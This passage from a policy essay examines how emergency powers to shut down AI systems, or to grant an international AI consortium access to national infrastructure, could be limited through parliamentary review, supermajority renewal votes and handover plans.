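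The clause is clearer than the MAGIC papers about who decides, and it adds some review. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate soon afterwards. But Parliament would not have to vote, so the shutdown could continue even if most members opposed it. The shutdown would also have no end date, and a data centre could not reopen until it had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

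The clause lets an operator go to court only when the minister uses enforcement powers against it on suspicion of breaking the rules. The High Court could then cancel or change the requirements and order compensation. The clause does not give this right to an operator that obeyed a shutdown order. That operator could probably still seek judicial review, but judges in those cases usually consider whether a decision was lawful and leave ministers to decide whether it was wise.

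The enforcement powers are also broad. The minister, or "a person designated" by the minister, could close premises, turn off systems and take "any other action necessary" to control the risk. The clause doesn't limit whom the minister may designate, so a minister could apparently choose an international AI consortium. "Any other action" might then include running the consortium's systems inside a British data centre, even though the clause was written to stop AI.

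Cato proposes that legislatures list the powers that apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping ones, such as seizing property or suspending unrelated laws. A consortium's charter could, for example, allow it to install a particular patch and disconnect infected machines, but forbid it to read private messages or use a hospital's data to train models. If the consortium then faced an attack that the drafters did not anticipate, members could add a power by a quick vote, which would at least make them discuss it.

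The British government did not endorse Sobel's clause, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The House of Commons debated it on 16 June with many other proposed changes, and the bill went to the House of Lords without it. In August the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a version that also covered AI providers and set a maximum penalty of two years in prison. His version appears in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

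His version contains a small drafting mistake in an important place. It inserts a new subsection on penalties without updating the numbers that follow, so the duty to tell operators about their right to go to court now refers to the penalties instead of the enforcement powers. Parliamentary lawyers could easily correct this, but correcting a similar mistake in a treaty might require the agreement of dozens of governments.

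Mondaq reports that the government resisted this version too, on the grounds that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, the head of the British cloud company Civo supports the power but thinks Britain also relies too much on foreign technology. His company would gain if customers switched to British services, but the problem is real, because a British shutdown order would not switch off a model running in Virginia. ITPro also reports that American legislators have proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act". Even if both countries passed such laws, each would still have to persuade the other to act on its warnings.

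In October the government proposed its own new clause for the bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Inspections might prevent some emergencies, but a permanent power to inspect can be used without an emergency, so limits on emergency powers would not restrain it.

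The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, asked for wider emergency powers for the government in September 2025. Nathan Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, published by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarizes the proposals. The government would be able to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models during a crisis. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. The Centre argues that the government lacks the powers it needs and relies too heavily on companies' voluntary promises.

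All these powers would belong to a national government, which suggests that a consortium could usefully be limited to recommending actions, which only the government of the country concerned could order. A British minister who gave the consortium access to a power grid would then have to defend the decision in Parliament, and the grid's owner could challenge it in a British court, much as Kadi challenged the EU's sanctions.

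The rule would achieve little if ministers approved every request because they could not judge the evidence. It would also fail if the attack was spreading from a country whose government refused to cooperate. Only the Security Council could then authorise entry without that government's consent, and its authorisation would also need limits.

### Making each renewal harder

Under Cato's proposal, a governor could declare an emergency and act in its first hours, but the declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short time, such as 14 days. Each renewal would need another vote and new evidence. But in the United States and France, legislatures renewed emergency powers many times by ordinary majorities.

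Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a stricter rule in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority in the legislature could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next extension would need 60 per cent of the vote, the one after that 70 per cent, and any further extension 80 per cent. Ackerman called this a "supermajoritarian escalator". On this timetable, the first vote at 80 per cent would come about six and a half months after the attack.

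Nearly everyone may support emergency measures just after an attack, but support usually falls as people become less afraid. Under the escalator, a power would survive only if the danger was still obvious to almost everyone. The escalator lets smaller and smaller minorities end a power, while a reverse veto lets a minority keep one in force.

South Africa's constitution has a milder version of the escalator. A state of emergency lasts up to 21 days, after which the National Assembly can extend it for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority, and later ones need 60 per cent. But in 2020 the government responded to COVID-19 under a separate disaster law, which let a minister renew the special rules every month without a vote. They lasted two years. A consortium could avoid an escalator in the same way if its charter offered an easier route, such as the unlimited "other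 agreements" in MacAskill's draft treaty.

Past votes give some idea of which powers an escalator would end. In 2024, Congress renewed section 702, the American surveillance power, with 65 per cent of the vote in the House of Representatives and 64 per cent in the Senate, so the renewal would have failed at a 70 per cent threshold. Britain's Coronavirus Act would have passed every step, since members of Parliament voted to keep its temporary powers with 93 per cent of the vote and later with 86 per cent. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 unanimously, which would meet any threshold. An escalator therefore works best on powers that already divide the voters, and does little for outsiders who suffer under a power that all the voters support.

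In MacAskill's AI project, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, the other founders 15 per cent and countries in good standing 10 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale, but companies that bought any of it would get no votes. The effect of an escalator would depend on whether those companies' shares still counted in the voting total.

| Who votes to renew | Share of the vote | 60% | 70% | 80% |
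|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All equity counts** | | | | |
| All nine founders | 67.0% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77.0% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| **Companies hold all 23%, which does not count** | | | | |
| All nine founders | 87.0% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The US and countries in good standing | 80.5% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| **The same, and countries in good standing have no votes** | | | | |
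| The US and one average founder | 80.4% | Pass | Pass | Pass |

If all the equity counts, the escalator works roughly as Ackerman intended. The founders could renew a power once, at 60 per cent, but would then need support from other countries. At 80 per cent, the founders and all the countries in good standing would together be three percentage points short, so some of the countries that had bought shares would have to agree.

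If company shares do not count, the escalator hardly restrains the founders. They would have 67 of 77 percentage points, or 87 per cent of the vote, and could renew a power for as long as they agreed. The United States and the countries in good standing could together renew it even if all eight other founders objected. If countries in good standing had no votes, the United States would need the support of only one other founder with an average share to pass the 80 per cent step.

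Counting countries as well as shares in renewal votes would solve much of this. MacAskill's main text already requires six of the nine founders to agree to major decisions. If that requirement rose with the escalator, renewals would need six founders at first, then seven, then eight. Any two founders could then block the last renewal, however many shares companies had bought.

Two founders could also end the power during an attack, or threaten to do so unless they got something in return. Russia used renewal deadlines this way to cut the number of border crossings for aid to Syria. The charter could limit the harm by giving repair teams two more weeks in networks that were still infected. A longer extension would let an expired power continue almost as before, which is the problem with section 702.

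The consortium could also try to return to needing only a simple majority by declaring a new emergency. To prevent this, the charter could treat a second declaration covering the same networks as a renewal of the first. Members might then disagree about whether an attack was new, so the charter should assign that decision to somebody other than the consortium.

### Removing the need for the power

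Strict voting rules for renewal are of limited use if members depend too heavily on the consortium to let its powers expire. If a country's hospitals run on the consortium's systems, its government will probably vote to renew the consortium's access even when it dislikes the terms. The consortium could reduce this dependence by giving states its patches, vaccine designs and defensive tools, so that their own engineers and scientists could take over.

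Operators may not install a remedy even when they have it. Two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft released a patch for the weakness that the attack exploited, but many organisations, including parts of Britain's health service, had not installed it. Besides the remedy, operators need trained staff and time to test the changes, so each grant of emergency power could include a handover plan with dates for supplying the patch, the monitoring tools and the training.

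The plan would also need a test of when the handover was complete. Sobel's clause would make data centres practise an emergency shutdown. Grid operators could likewise practise running their networks for a day without the consortium, and its access would end when they succeeded. Regular practice would show governments how long a full replacement would take. They might be much more willing to end the consortium's access if they knew that replacing it would take three months than if they guessed that it might take two years.

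Poor countries would find this hardest, so the consortium's access might last longest where governments had the least power to object. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest regional crisis centres and shared facilities for investigating and monitoring incidents, for countries that cannot afford their own. Those countries would remain dependent on the consortium if it ran the centres, so governments in each region should own them and employ the staff.

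States would also need copies of the tools that they could run themselves. In the June debate recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, pointed to a recent American decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. A government that rented its main defence from a foreign supplier could lose it just as suddenly.

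MPs voted 255 to 77 against making the government write a strategy for relying less on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Governments may be reluctant to pay for independence while the foreign service still works.

Another amendment in the same debate would have stopped any one IT provider from managing the systems of a whole sector. A charter could similarly let the consortium run the defences of no more than half of a country's grid operators in normal times. The other half would keep engineers who knew how to work without it. The consortium could exceed the limit during an attack, but when it withdrew, it would have to leave the extra networks first.

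The consortium would sometimes be right to refuse to hand something over to its members. A tool that finds weaknesses for a defender can also find them for an attacker, and attackers can study a patch to learn how to break into machines that don't have it yet. But the consortium could also use safety as an excuse to keep its members dependent, so members could ask several national AI safety institutes to review each refusal. Patches and vaccine designs would usually be much safer to share than a general-purpose frontier model.

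If attackers changed their methods every week, each patch would soon be out of date, and members might need the consortium's help for years. Calling this an emergency would no longer make sense, so members would do better to end the emergency power and buy the help under an ordinary contract, with a price, a fixed term and a right to cancel.
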